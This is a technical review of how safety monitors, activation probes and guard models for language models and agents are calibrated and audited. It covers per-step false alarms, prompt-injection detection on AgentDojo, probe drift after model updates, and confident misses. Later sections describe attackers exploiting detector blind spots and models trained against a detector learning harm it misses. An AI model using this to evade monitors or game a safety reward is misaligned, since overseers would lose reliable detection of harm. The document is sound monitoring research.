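An agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and a monitor that scores each action can raise a false alarm at every step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out the effect. Suppose each harmless step has a 5% chance of an alarm, and the steps are independent. The chance of no alarm is 0.95 for one step and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 for ten, so

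Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per step would therefore interrupt 40% of harmless ten-step tasks and 64% of harmless twenty-step tasks. To keep the rate per task at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5% for ten steps and 0.05% for a hundred.

Real steps are rarely independent. If one odd file name triggers the monitor at every step, the alarms all fall on the same few tasks, and the rate per task could be as low as 5%. If no two alarms fall on the same task, it is 50%. The rate per step can't distinguish these cases, however many steps a team tests, so the team has to measure both error rates per task. Compounding isn't an argument against monitoring each step, because extra steps also give the monitor more chances to catch a harmful task.

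A simple way to do this is to take the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold from those maxima. Alfano and colleagues similarly scored every token but set thresholds by session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on two sets of harmful interactions with language models. A safe sequence counted as one false alarm if any of its scores crossed the threshold. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits on both datasets. The detection rate was close to 100% for a detector trained to judge partial text, but stayed below 80% for Llama Guard on conversations between chatbots and people trying to provoke them.

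### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

Setting a threshold on task maxima reduces the sample, because a ten-step task now counts as one case. Suppose a team has m independent harmless cases and uses the strictest threshold they support, flagging only scores above the highest of the m. The true false alarm rate can still exceed 5%, but only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the team needs

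0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 cases. Gao uses this formula, which also gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for the 0.1% level at which Anthropic set its classifiers.

One method that Schirmer and colleagues tested gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the false alarm rate stays within the limit on average over possible calibration samples. For a 5% limit, it needs only 19 harmless cases. But with the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores, the true false alarm rate would exceed 5% in about 38% of samples.

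A team can certify a threshold with 59 harmless cases, but that threshold will be too strict. It is the highest of the 59 scores, which gives an average false alarm rate of only 1.7%, so the monitor will miss harm that a 5% rate would have caught. With 372 harmless cases, the team could use a less strict threshold, the twelfth-highest score, and have the same guarantee.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

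Gao applied these rules to probes in four settings. In each, the audit compared a monitor that used visible text, one that used the model's internal activations, and one that used both. The table shows the results for the combined monitor.

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Detection, 5% setting | Actual false alarms | Detection, 10% setting | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes user messages | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
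| Refusals by a small model | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| An agent obeying injected instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| A web agent failing its task | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

Only the third setting is about harm in the usual sense. The messages in the first come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), whose best probe caught 43% of high-stakes messages at a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how much was at stake in each message and dropped the ambiguous ones. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but also removes many of the items for which a probability near 0.5 would be right.

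Detection in the first setting is low partly because the threshold is strict. Gao had 69 harmless calibration cases, so the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms was set at the highest score among them, and the actual false alarm rate was 0.7%. The monitor would have caught more harmful cases with a threshold that produced the full 5%.

The third setting uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. Gao had an agent try each case ten times and scored every attempt just after the agent received the planted text. A case counted as a detection if any of its harmful attempts scored above the threshold, and as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts did. A case with both kinds of attempt could count as both. Each extra attempt at a task adds another chance of a detection or false alarm, just as each extra step within a task would.

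One activation monitor had the highest AUC in this setting, 0.922. But of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt, it caught none at the threshold set for 5% false alarms and four at the threshold set for 10%. The AUC is based on how single attempts rank, while the detection rate depends on the highest score in each case. The monitor also raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both were stricter than the test cases required.

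The other monitors instead raised too many false alarms. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% for the main activation monitor (14 of 75 cases) and 20.0% for both the text and combined monitors (15 of 75). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may be enough to explain the excess. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a guard that scores each action before an agent takes it. With thresholds set using the maximum scores of safe runs from one benchmark, the guard flagged 3.7% of new safe runs on that benchmark but 29.4% of safe runs on AgentDojo.

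Gao warns that the AgentDojo evidence is thin. The plan, fixed in advance, required at least 40 cases with a harmful attempt. There were 38, so Gao labels the result "support-insufficient" and did not add more. A monitor that caught none of the 38 could still have a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The results also depend on the number of attempts per case. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught 2 of 38 harmful cases with ten attempts per case, but 5 of 14 when Gao counted only the first attempt. The fourth setting had 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to certify even a 10% threshold, so Gao set none. A monitor without a threshold never raises a false alarm, so Gao does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

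In the second setting, AUC fell while detection rose. Gao retrained the activation monitor to rank well at false alarm rates up to 10%, ignoring the rest of the ROC curve. AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A team choosing by AUC would have kept the worse monitor. However, this was an exploratory experiment that Gao ran after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

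### What a score per step says about a whole task

A per-step Brier score can measure how well a detector predicts either whether the current action is harmful or whether the task will end in harm, depending on how the steps are labelled.

With the first label, a good score means that the probabilities are accurate for a typical step. Recalibration can improve them a lot. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, scores the risk of an agent's plan. Fitting a simple curve to those scores cut ECE by a factor of about 6.5 on a small synthetic benchmark. *TRACE* (a tracking system for embodied agents, not the guard-model benchmark of the same name) scores the risk of a collision at every step. Isotonic regression fitted on one run cut the Brier score about thirteenfold on four others, to 0.015. Its alarm threshold of 0.868 corresponded to a risk of 11%. Part of the error arose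 because the scores predicted a different event from the one tested, as with ProbGuard's baselines. In training, every step of a run that ended in a collision counted as positive, but in the test a step counted only if a collision followed within a few steps.

Accurate probabilities for steps don't combine into an accurate probability for the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove this with a coin. Suppose an agent has to succeed at two steps, and both depend on the same toss. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds. In both cases each step succeeds half the time, so a monitor that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25 per step. Multiplying its probabilities gives 0.25 for the task, which is wrong in both cases. For two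 steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

Chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

A score per step contains no information about ρ. Early mistakes often lead to later ones, which makes ρ positive, so multiplying the per-step probabilities will usually underestimate the chance that a task goes well.

Labelling each step is also hard. In one of DreamGuard's examples, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine, and only the last one exposes the file. A monitor that raised the alarm when the agent moved the file would be useful, but a test based on step labels would count this as a false alarm. On the three benchmarks without their own step labels, two annotators chose exactly the same first harmful step in 80% to 88% of cases.

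The second label avoids these problems. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) score the probability at every step against the final outcome of the task. They prove that the weighted sum of these scores is strictly proper if the weights are positive and fixed in advance, even though the steps depend on one another. In their main test, an agent stated its confidence of success at each step of 201 customer-service tasks. Recalibration changed AUC by only 0.01 but reduced log loss by 5.67. Much of the original loss must have come from stated confidences very close to 1 on tasks that failed, because a confidence of 0.95 on a failed task gives a log loss of only 3.0. After recalibration, the agent's log loss was just 0.008 better than that of a constant forecast, so its confidence had almost no sharpness.

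Honest forecasts of the final outcome also limit how far alarms can compound. Suppose a team flags a task the first time its stated risk reaches c. If the forecast is right given everything seen so far, the task has at least a c chance of ending in harm if left alone. At least a share c of the flagged tasks would therefore end in harm. If b is the share of all tasks that would do so, then

Share of tasks flagged ≤ b / c

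With b = 1% and c = 20%, the team would flag at most 5% of tasks, however many steps each task has. This result requires the forecast at each step to be right given the whole history. Ordinary calibration isn't enough, because it only requires forecasts to be right on average among steps with the same score.

Even with the second label, a single average can hide how a monitor performs at different steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proves that the best achievable Brier score never gets worse as a task unfolds, because more of the outcome is already settled. A monitor tested mostly on late steps will therefore look better than one tested on early steps, where a warning is more useful. In experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues found overconfidence at late steps that disappeared when they pooled all the steps. A Brier score also doesn't show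 whether the alarm came before an irreversible action. Two tasks with a 10% risk need different treatment if one agent is about to read a file and the other is about to delete a database.

To determine how well a monitor works on whole tasks, a team would need the final outcomes of many independent tasks, along with each task's scores, first alarm and first irreversible action. Live traffic can't provide all of this, because when a monitor stops a task, the team can't see how it would have ended. Raghu and colleagues' method can correct for tasks that end at a fixed step limit, but not for tasks that end because a monitor judged them risky. Discarding unfinished tasks could also bias the results. In Raghu and colleagues' online shopping test, the 145 tasks that hit the step limit were three times as long as the 163 that finished, and probably harder. In a sandbox, where no action has real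 consequences, the team could run flagged tasks to the end. It could also restart each task several times from the same step, as Huang and colleagues did with partial responses, and compare the monitor's probability with the share of runs that end in harm.

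## Do the probabilities survive new base rates, new models and attackers?

A test in a sandbox or on a benchmark measures calibration on one mix of items at one moment. The case for scoring probabilities depends on them still being right in use. But harm is usually much rarer in use than in a test, inputs arrive in new formats, developers replace the models that detectors depend on, and some users try to get harmful content through. A change in the rate of harm is the easiest of these to correct.

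### Correcting for a new base rate

Take all the items that get a particular score. Let f₁ be the share of harmful items that get it and f₀ the share of harmless items that do. If the base rate is b, the odds of harm at this score are

odds = [b / (1 − b)] × [f₁ / f₀]

Only the first factor depends on the base rate. If the base rate changes from b₀ to b and nothing else changes, then

new odds = old odds × [b / (1 − b)] ÷ [b₀ / (1 − b₀)]

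Suppose a detector is calibrated on a balanced test set and gives an item a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one item in 1,000 is harmful, the odds for that item fall to 9 × (0.001/0.999) = 0.009, so the corrected probability is 0.9%.

The correction also changes the threshold for flagging. On this traffic, an operator with a cost ratio c of 0.05 should flag only items that score at least 0.981 on the balanced scale. A threshold of 0.5 on that scale would suit an operator who considers a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

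The formula assumes that f₁ and f₀ stay the same. In their paper on clinical priorities, Flores and colleagues argue that this often holds in medicine, because a disease causes much the same symptoms however common it is. The assumption is less safe for harm detectors, because the harmful prompts a service receives may be quite unlike those in a benchmark.

The correction also needs both base rates. If the new one is unknown, a team can estimate it from unlabelled traffic. The team guesses a base rate, corrects every score for it, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests this method on several models, including Jev. In a simulation, the estimate got worse as calibration worsened, especially for underconfident scores, but it was still much closer to the truth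 than with no correction. The method can't correct a probability of exactly zero, because zero odds stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. In these tests, Jev chose among a set of candidate answers and sometimes gave the correct one a probability of zero.

### Every Brier score looks good when harm is rare

If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a detector with no skill can get a Brier score of 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999 by always giving a 0.001 probability of harm.

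The next table shows detectors A and B at this base rate instead of their original 10%. Correction lowers the probability for A's upper group from 22.5% to 0.26% and for B's lower group from 6.25% to 0.06%. B's upper group stays at 100%. The last column is a bounded score, the average cost over cost ratios from 0 to 0.01, multiplied by a million.

| Base rate of 0.1% | Brier score | Brier skill score | Average cost × 1,000,000 |
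|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0 | 945 |
| A, corrected | 0.000998 | 0.001 | 877 |
| B, corrected | 0.000600 | 0.400 | 579 |
| A, uncorrected | 0.0182 | −17.3 | 4,995 |
| B, uncorrected | 0.0044 | −3.4 | 4,995 |

All five Brier scores would count as excellent on balanced data. The skill score shows that B is useful and that A barely improves on a constant prediction. Without the correction, both are much worse than a constant prediction. A does better on the bounded score, which counts only users who worry a great deal about misses. Even so, A is now better than B only if a miss is at least 690 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with about six times at the original base rate.

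*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used Jev to extract facts from police reports of car crashes in Texas. Jev's Brier score was 0.0045, almost the same as uncorrected B's, but its skill score was 0.83 because 2.7% of the answers in the data were positive.

A team can calculate these figures for a harmful share of one in 1,000 by reweighting a balanced test set, counting each harmful item as 0.002 of an item and each harmless one as 1.998. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses this method to test classifiers that judge images and text, at unsafe shares of 25%, 10% and 5%. It compares a single prompt, selected for its log loss, with an average over prompts. Averaging had the better log loss in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset at both 25% and 10%, and in 12 at 5%. It had the better ECE in 13 combinations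 at 25% but only 10 at 5%, so the comparison was more stable under log loss.

### Averaging over base rates

The base rate is often unknown in advance, and it may differ between services. Flores and colleagues show that a calibrated detector's AUC equals its average accuracy over a set of base rates that depends on the detector's own scores. (The published theorem has an extra factor of ½, which would give a perfect detector an AUC of 0.5.) For A, the base rates are 28% and 87%, though no chatbot company expects 87% of its traffic to be harmful. For B, they are 0% and 62.5%. Hand's objection to AUC applies here too, with base rates in place of cost ratios.

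They instead fix the cost ratio and average the cost over base rates between the lowest and highest plausible values. They weight this range evenly in log-odds, as log loss does with cost ratios. The result is a form of log loss that first adjusts each probability for the cost ratio and then limits it to the chosen range.

Suppose c is 0.05, a miss counts as a loss of 1, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1/19. If the base rate is between 0.01% and 1%, A is useless because even its upper group never reaches a 5% chance of harm. Flagging B's upper group reduces the total loss by 40% at every base rate in that range.

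If the range of base rates is instead 0.1% to 10%, the average loss is 0.0121 for A and 0.0130 for B. B is better whenever the base rate is below 3.5%, which covers about three quarters of this range. A still has the lower average because mistakes are far more numerous when harm is common, so the top of the range affects the average most. A team using this method should therefore choose the upper limit of the range most carefully.

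### Scores in steps of 0.01

Jev has a limitation that its developer did not document. Rafe and Das found that its probabilities come in steps of 0.01, and that it never returned zero in 2.4 million answers. Its average score therefore can't be below 0.01. A calibrated detector's average score equals the base rate, so Jev's raw scores can't be calibrated for anything rarer than one item in 100, however well it ranks the items.

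Rafe and Das prove a general version. Let δ be the smallest positive score a detector can give and w the share of items to which it gives exactly zero. Every other item scores at least δ, so the average score is at least δ(1 − w). If the detector is calibrated, the average is b, and so

w ≥ 1 − b/δ

If a detector gives probabilities in steps of 0.01 and the base rate is 0.1%, it can be perfectly calibrated only if at least 90% of items get exactly zero and none of those are harmful. If no item gets zero, the calibration error is at least 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, nine times the base rate. The language models that Alfano and colleagues tested give whole-number scores from 0 to 100, which have the same limit if read as percentages.

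Jev gave 0.12% of the crash reports a probability above 0.5 of mentioning a pregnancy, but its average probability was 1.18%. Reports at the minimum score of 0.01 contributed 80% of that average. If a harm detector had the same minimum, an operator who treated its scores as true probabilities and had a cost ratio below 0.01 would flag everything.

Recalibration helps because it can map a score of 0.01 to something much smaller. Rafe and Das had people check 2,416 of Jev's answers and found a true rate of 2.7%, compared with Jev's average probability of 4.8%. Fitting a correction on half the reports reduced ECE on the other half from 0.023 to 0.007. But a correction can't separate two items that both score 0.01. If harm is very rare, many useful distinctions lie below 0.01, which is a good reason to prefer detectors that expose their logits.

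### New kinds of input

A base-rate correction can't help if the scores stop separating harmful items from harmless ones. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tests classifiers of mass-shooting risk on data from a source they were not trained on. Even after correction with the new source's true base rates, the classifiers still found none of the highest-risk cases in any of five runs, because their scores on the new data contained no information the correction could use.

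*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate the chance that a guard model's verdict is right. On 13 datasets kept out of training, the best combination had an average ECE of 0.206, so its confidence was typically off by about 20 percentage points.

The best evidence on new formats comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*. They started with the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its ECE averaged 6.5% on eight benchmarks of prompts and responses, the formats it was built for, but 43% on three benchmarks of agent behaviour and custom policies. Every other public guard model they tested also had an ECE above 30% on at least one of those three.

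Pham and colleagues then trained a new version, UniGuard, on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. One part of the training compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the probability it gives the right label on other versions. It penalizes the model if the confidence is higher than that probability, and penalizes it less if the confidence is lower. The table shows ECE on the three benchmarks, and then a test of whether a confidence threshold carries over.

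| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, original Qwen3Guard | 49% | 41% | 40% |
| ECE, UniGuard without the confidence penalty | 26% | 38% | 25% |
| ECE, temperature scaling instead of the penalty | 22% | 21% | 12% |
| ECE, full UniGuard | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Items decided automatically, without the penalty | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| Items decided automatically, full UniGuard | 73% | 78% | 76% |

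The versions with and without the penalty have almost the same average F1, so a team comparing only verdicts would have no reason to prefer either. Temperature scaling was much less effective than the penalty. The researchers fitted the temperature on UniGuard's own development data, and it only partly suited the new benchmarks.

For the threshold test, Pham and colleagues chose a confidence level at which the guard would classify at least 80% of the development items itself and refer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the new benchmarks, the same level left about 60% of items for review without the penalty, three times the planned workload, and about a quarter with it.

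The full version had a lower F1 on the items it decided (67% to 82%) than the version without the penalty (80% to 88%), because the latter decided only the easier cases. Pham and colleagues don't compare the two at the same workload. The test shows that the penalty makes the amount of review more predictable, which matters to anyone who has to hire reviewers, but not that the right cases go to review.

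### A new model under an old probe

Probes have a further problem because they take a model's activations as input, and a company may replace that model every few months. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of 16 public model updates. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same probe and threshold on the new model.

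They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which makes 18 comparisons. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five examples.

| Update | False alarms, relative to before | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4× | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8× | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
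| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2× | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055× | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9× | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first example, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over many random splits of the data. AUC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any other comparison. The fourth example is more dangerous because the probe lost half its detection rate and an operator would notice only fewer flags.

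AUC misses these changes because an update can raise or lower all the scores together. If the harmless scores followed a bell curve, increasing them by 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 15%. If the harmful scores rose by the same amount, every pair would stay in the same order. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. In 63 comparisons across several layers of the models, the changes in average and spread together predicted the new false alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for the change in average alone.

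Shire and Kim measured only thresholds, but the chance that a prompt with a given score is harmful must have changed too. If 1% of prompts are harmful, 28% of those at or above the threshold would be harmful with the old Mistral model, but only 5% with the new one. The probe's scores would still convert to the same probabilities as before, so a Brier score from before the update would be a poor guide to how accurate the probabilities are after it.

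The team can fix this by keeping the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, scoring them again with the new model and resetting the threshold. This needs no new labels. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this fix, it brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target. For the Mistral update, the detection rate was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset, so the probe had become a little worse as well as miscalibrated.

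The stored prompts can also show whether the false alarm rate has changed. Shire and Kim estimated the size of the change from the average and spread of the prompts' scores. Their check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A check based on AUC caught 2% of the changed cases.

The models in the study are small and fairly old, so the size of the problem for current systems is uncertain. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine comparisons, which all started from a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions). Updates between finished chat models were usually milder, but the two halves of the study also used different data and input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Updates that make a model safer may be the most likely to disturb its probe. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning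 a model on safety data disturbed the probe far more than fine-tuning it on general instructions. After 25 training steps, the false alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with one safety dataset and 1.6 times with the general one.

### Confident misses hidden in the average

A detector can be calibrated on average but badly wrong about an identifiable group of items. Suppose 1,000 items all score 0.05 and 50 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated on average. Of these items, 900 are ordinary questions, of which 5 (0.6%) are harmful, and 100 are medical questions, of which 45 (45%) are harmful. An operator with a cost ratio of 0.1 would let all 1,000 through, although they should flag every medical question. In the split by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, this error counts as lost information, not miscalibration. Recalibrating the score can fix it only if the correction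 also takes the topic into account.

Such groups are even harder to see when harm is rare. Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that m confidently missed items in a test set of N add at most m/N to ECE. If a test set of 100,000 includes 100 harmful items that a detector scores near 0, those items add at most 0.001 to ECE, even if they are the only harmful items in the set.

Biswas also measured this in prompt-injection detectors. On one test set of 60 harmful and 778 harmless documents, a detector had an ECE of 0.062, which Biswas considers low enough to pass a standard audit. On the harmful documents alone, its ECE was 0.907. As with Hu's class-by-class figures, this is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because a perfectly calibrated detector that gave every document the base rate of 7.2% would have a slightly higher ECE on the harmful documents, 0.928.

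But the first figure isn't reassuring either, since a detector that scored every document 0 would have an ECE of 0.072. The share of low-scoring documents that are harmful is more useful to know. If nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, the two published figures imply that about 54 harmful documents scored near 0. They would make up about 6.5% of the low-scoring documents, which is too many for anyone with a cost ratio of 0.05.

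Another option is to count confident mistakes directly. Lek and colleagues report the share of items that each guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard ranks items very well but had a much higher share of these mistakes than LLaDA-Guard.

Jev is a clearer example. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,609 human-labelled responses, of which 267 were harmful. Its ECE was 0.014 and its AUC was 0.954. They treated a verdict as confident if its probability was at least 93%, and sent the other 19.4% to a second judge. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful responses (11%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one.

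| Detector | ECE | Harmful responses confidently passed, of 267 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.014 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.049 | 29 |
| WildGuard | 0.056 | 33 |

When the same share of responses goes to the second judge, Jev is three to four times better calibrated than the other two but misses about as much harm.

These misses are consistent with Jev's low ECE. Jev made about 1,300 confident verdicts, and at least 1,060 of them must have been passes, because every response it confidently flagged was harmful. The 30 misses are between 2.3% and 2.8% of the confident passes. Jev's stated probability of harm for a confident pass can be as high as 7%, so a calibrated detector could easily have this many misses. But a low ECE doesn't show whether the misses are scattered at random or concentrated in one kind of response.

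The confident misses seem to be concentrated, since Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of the same 30 responses. If the errors were independent, it would have confidently passed about 3. A new version of Jev made 29 confident misses and still no confident false alarms. Raising the confidence level to 99% would cut the misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but send 63% of all responses to the second judge.

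Concentrated misses are especially serious when the people sending harmful content can adapt. Suppose a detector gives low scores to 1% of harmful items and to nearly all harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, a low-scoring item has about a 0.001% chance of being harmful. If all the harmful items came from that 1%, a low-scoring item's chance of being harmful would be about 0.1%, a hundred times higher. Correcting for the base rate would not reveal the change, because the base rate is the same in both cases. Biswas set three detectors' thresholds on one dataset and applied them to several others. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

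### Training a model against a detector

Training can put similar pressure on a detector without any human attacker. A company may use a detector's score as a reward to train a language model to write responses that the detector rates as safe. The model could learn to avoid harm or to produce the kinds of harm that the detector misses.

Lee and colleagues tested this with Jev and two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In most runs, the reward for answering a harmful prompt was one minus Jev's probability of harm. Two other detectors, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, judged the responses but did not influence the training. The researchers measured the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed. They also multiplied this share by the harm rate to get the percentage of all responses to harmful prompts that were harmful and confidently passed by Jev.

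They also tried a yes-or-no reward: 1 if Jev's probability was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The table uses Qwen3Guard's judgments to compare Llama's first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward | Harm rate | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14% → 18% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 13% → 32% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
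| Yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14% → 24% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10% → 30% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

With the probability as the reward, the amount fell in all 11 runs, and in seven by more than chance would explain. The share rose in nine runs. Training removed detectable harm faster than harm that Jev couldn't detect, so Jev missed a larger share of what remained. Someone who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the model was learning to exploit Jev.

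With the yes-or-no reward, the amount of harm that the detector confidently passed rose significantly in both runs. HarmBench, a standard benchmark, would not have shown this, because the success rate of attacks on it fell from 29% to about 16% in both runs. With the probability reward, the rate was lower, at 4% and 15%.

A likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward discards most of the information in Jev's score. Responses scored 0.49 and 0.01 get the same yes-or-no reward, but very different rewards when the reward uses the probability. The training method compares eight responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward and for 70% to 75% with the probability reward.

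The comparison rests on two yes-or-no runs with one model. In a breakdown done afterwards, the increase was concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 for other prompts. When judged by gpt-oss-120b, the change on the health prompts was not significant. Using probabilities doesn't always prevent an increase. When the researchers used WildGuard's probability as the reward, the amount of confidently passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard, but according to gpt-oss-120b it rose in both runs and doubled in one.

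People judged far fewer of these responses harmful than the detectors did. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from late in two of the probability runs. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe or controversial, and only 13% of those 60 were harmful according to the final labels. The annotators often disagreed, and they never agreed that any of the 60 was harmful. The absolute amounts in the table are therefore probably too high, though the comparison between rewards may still hold.

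The audit also tested whether a second judge would help. Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful according to the final labels. GPT-4o-mini, the second judge in the study, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one each.
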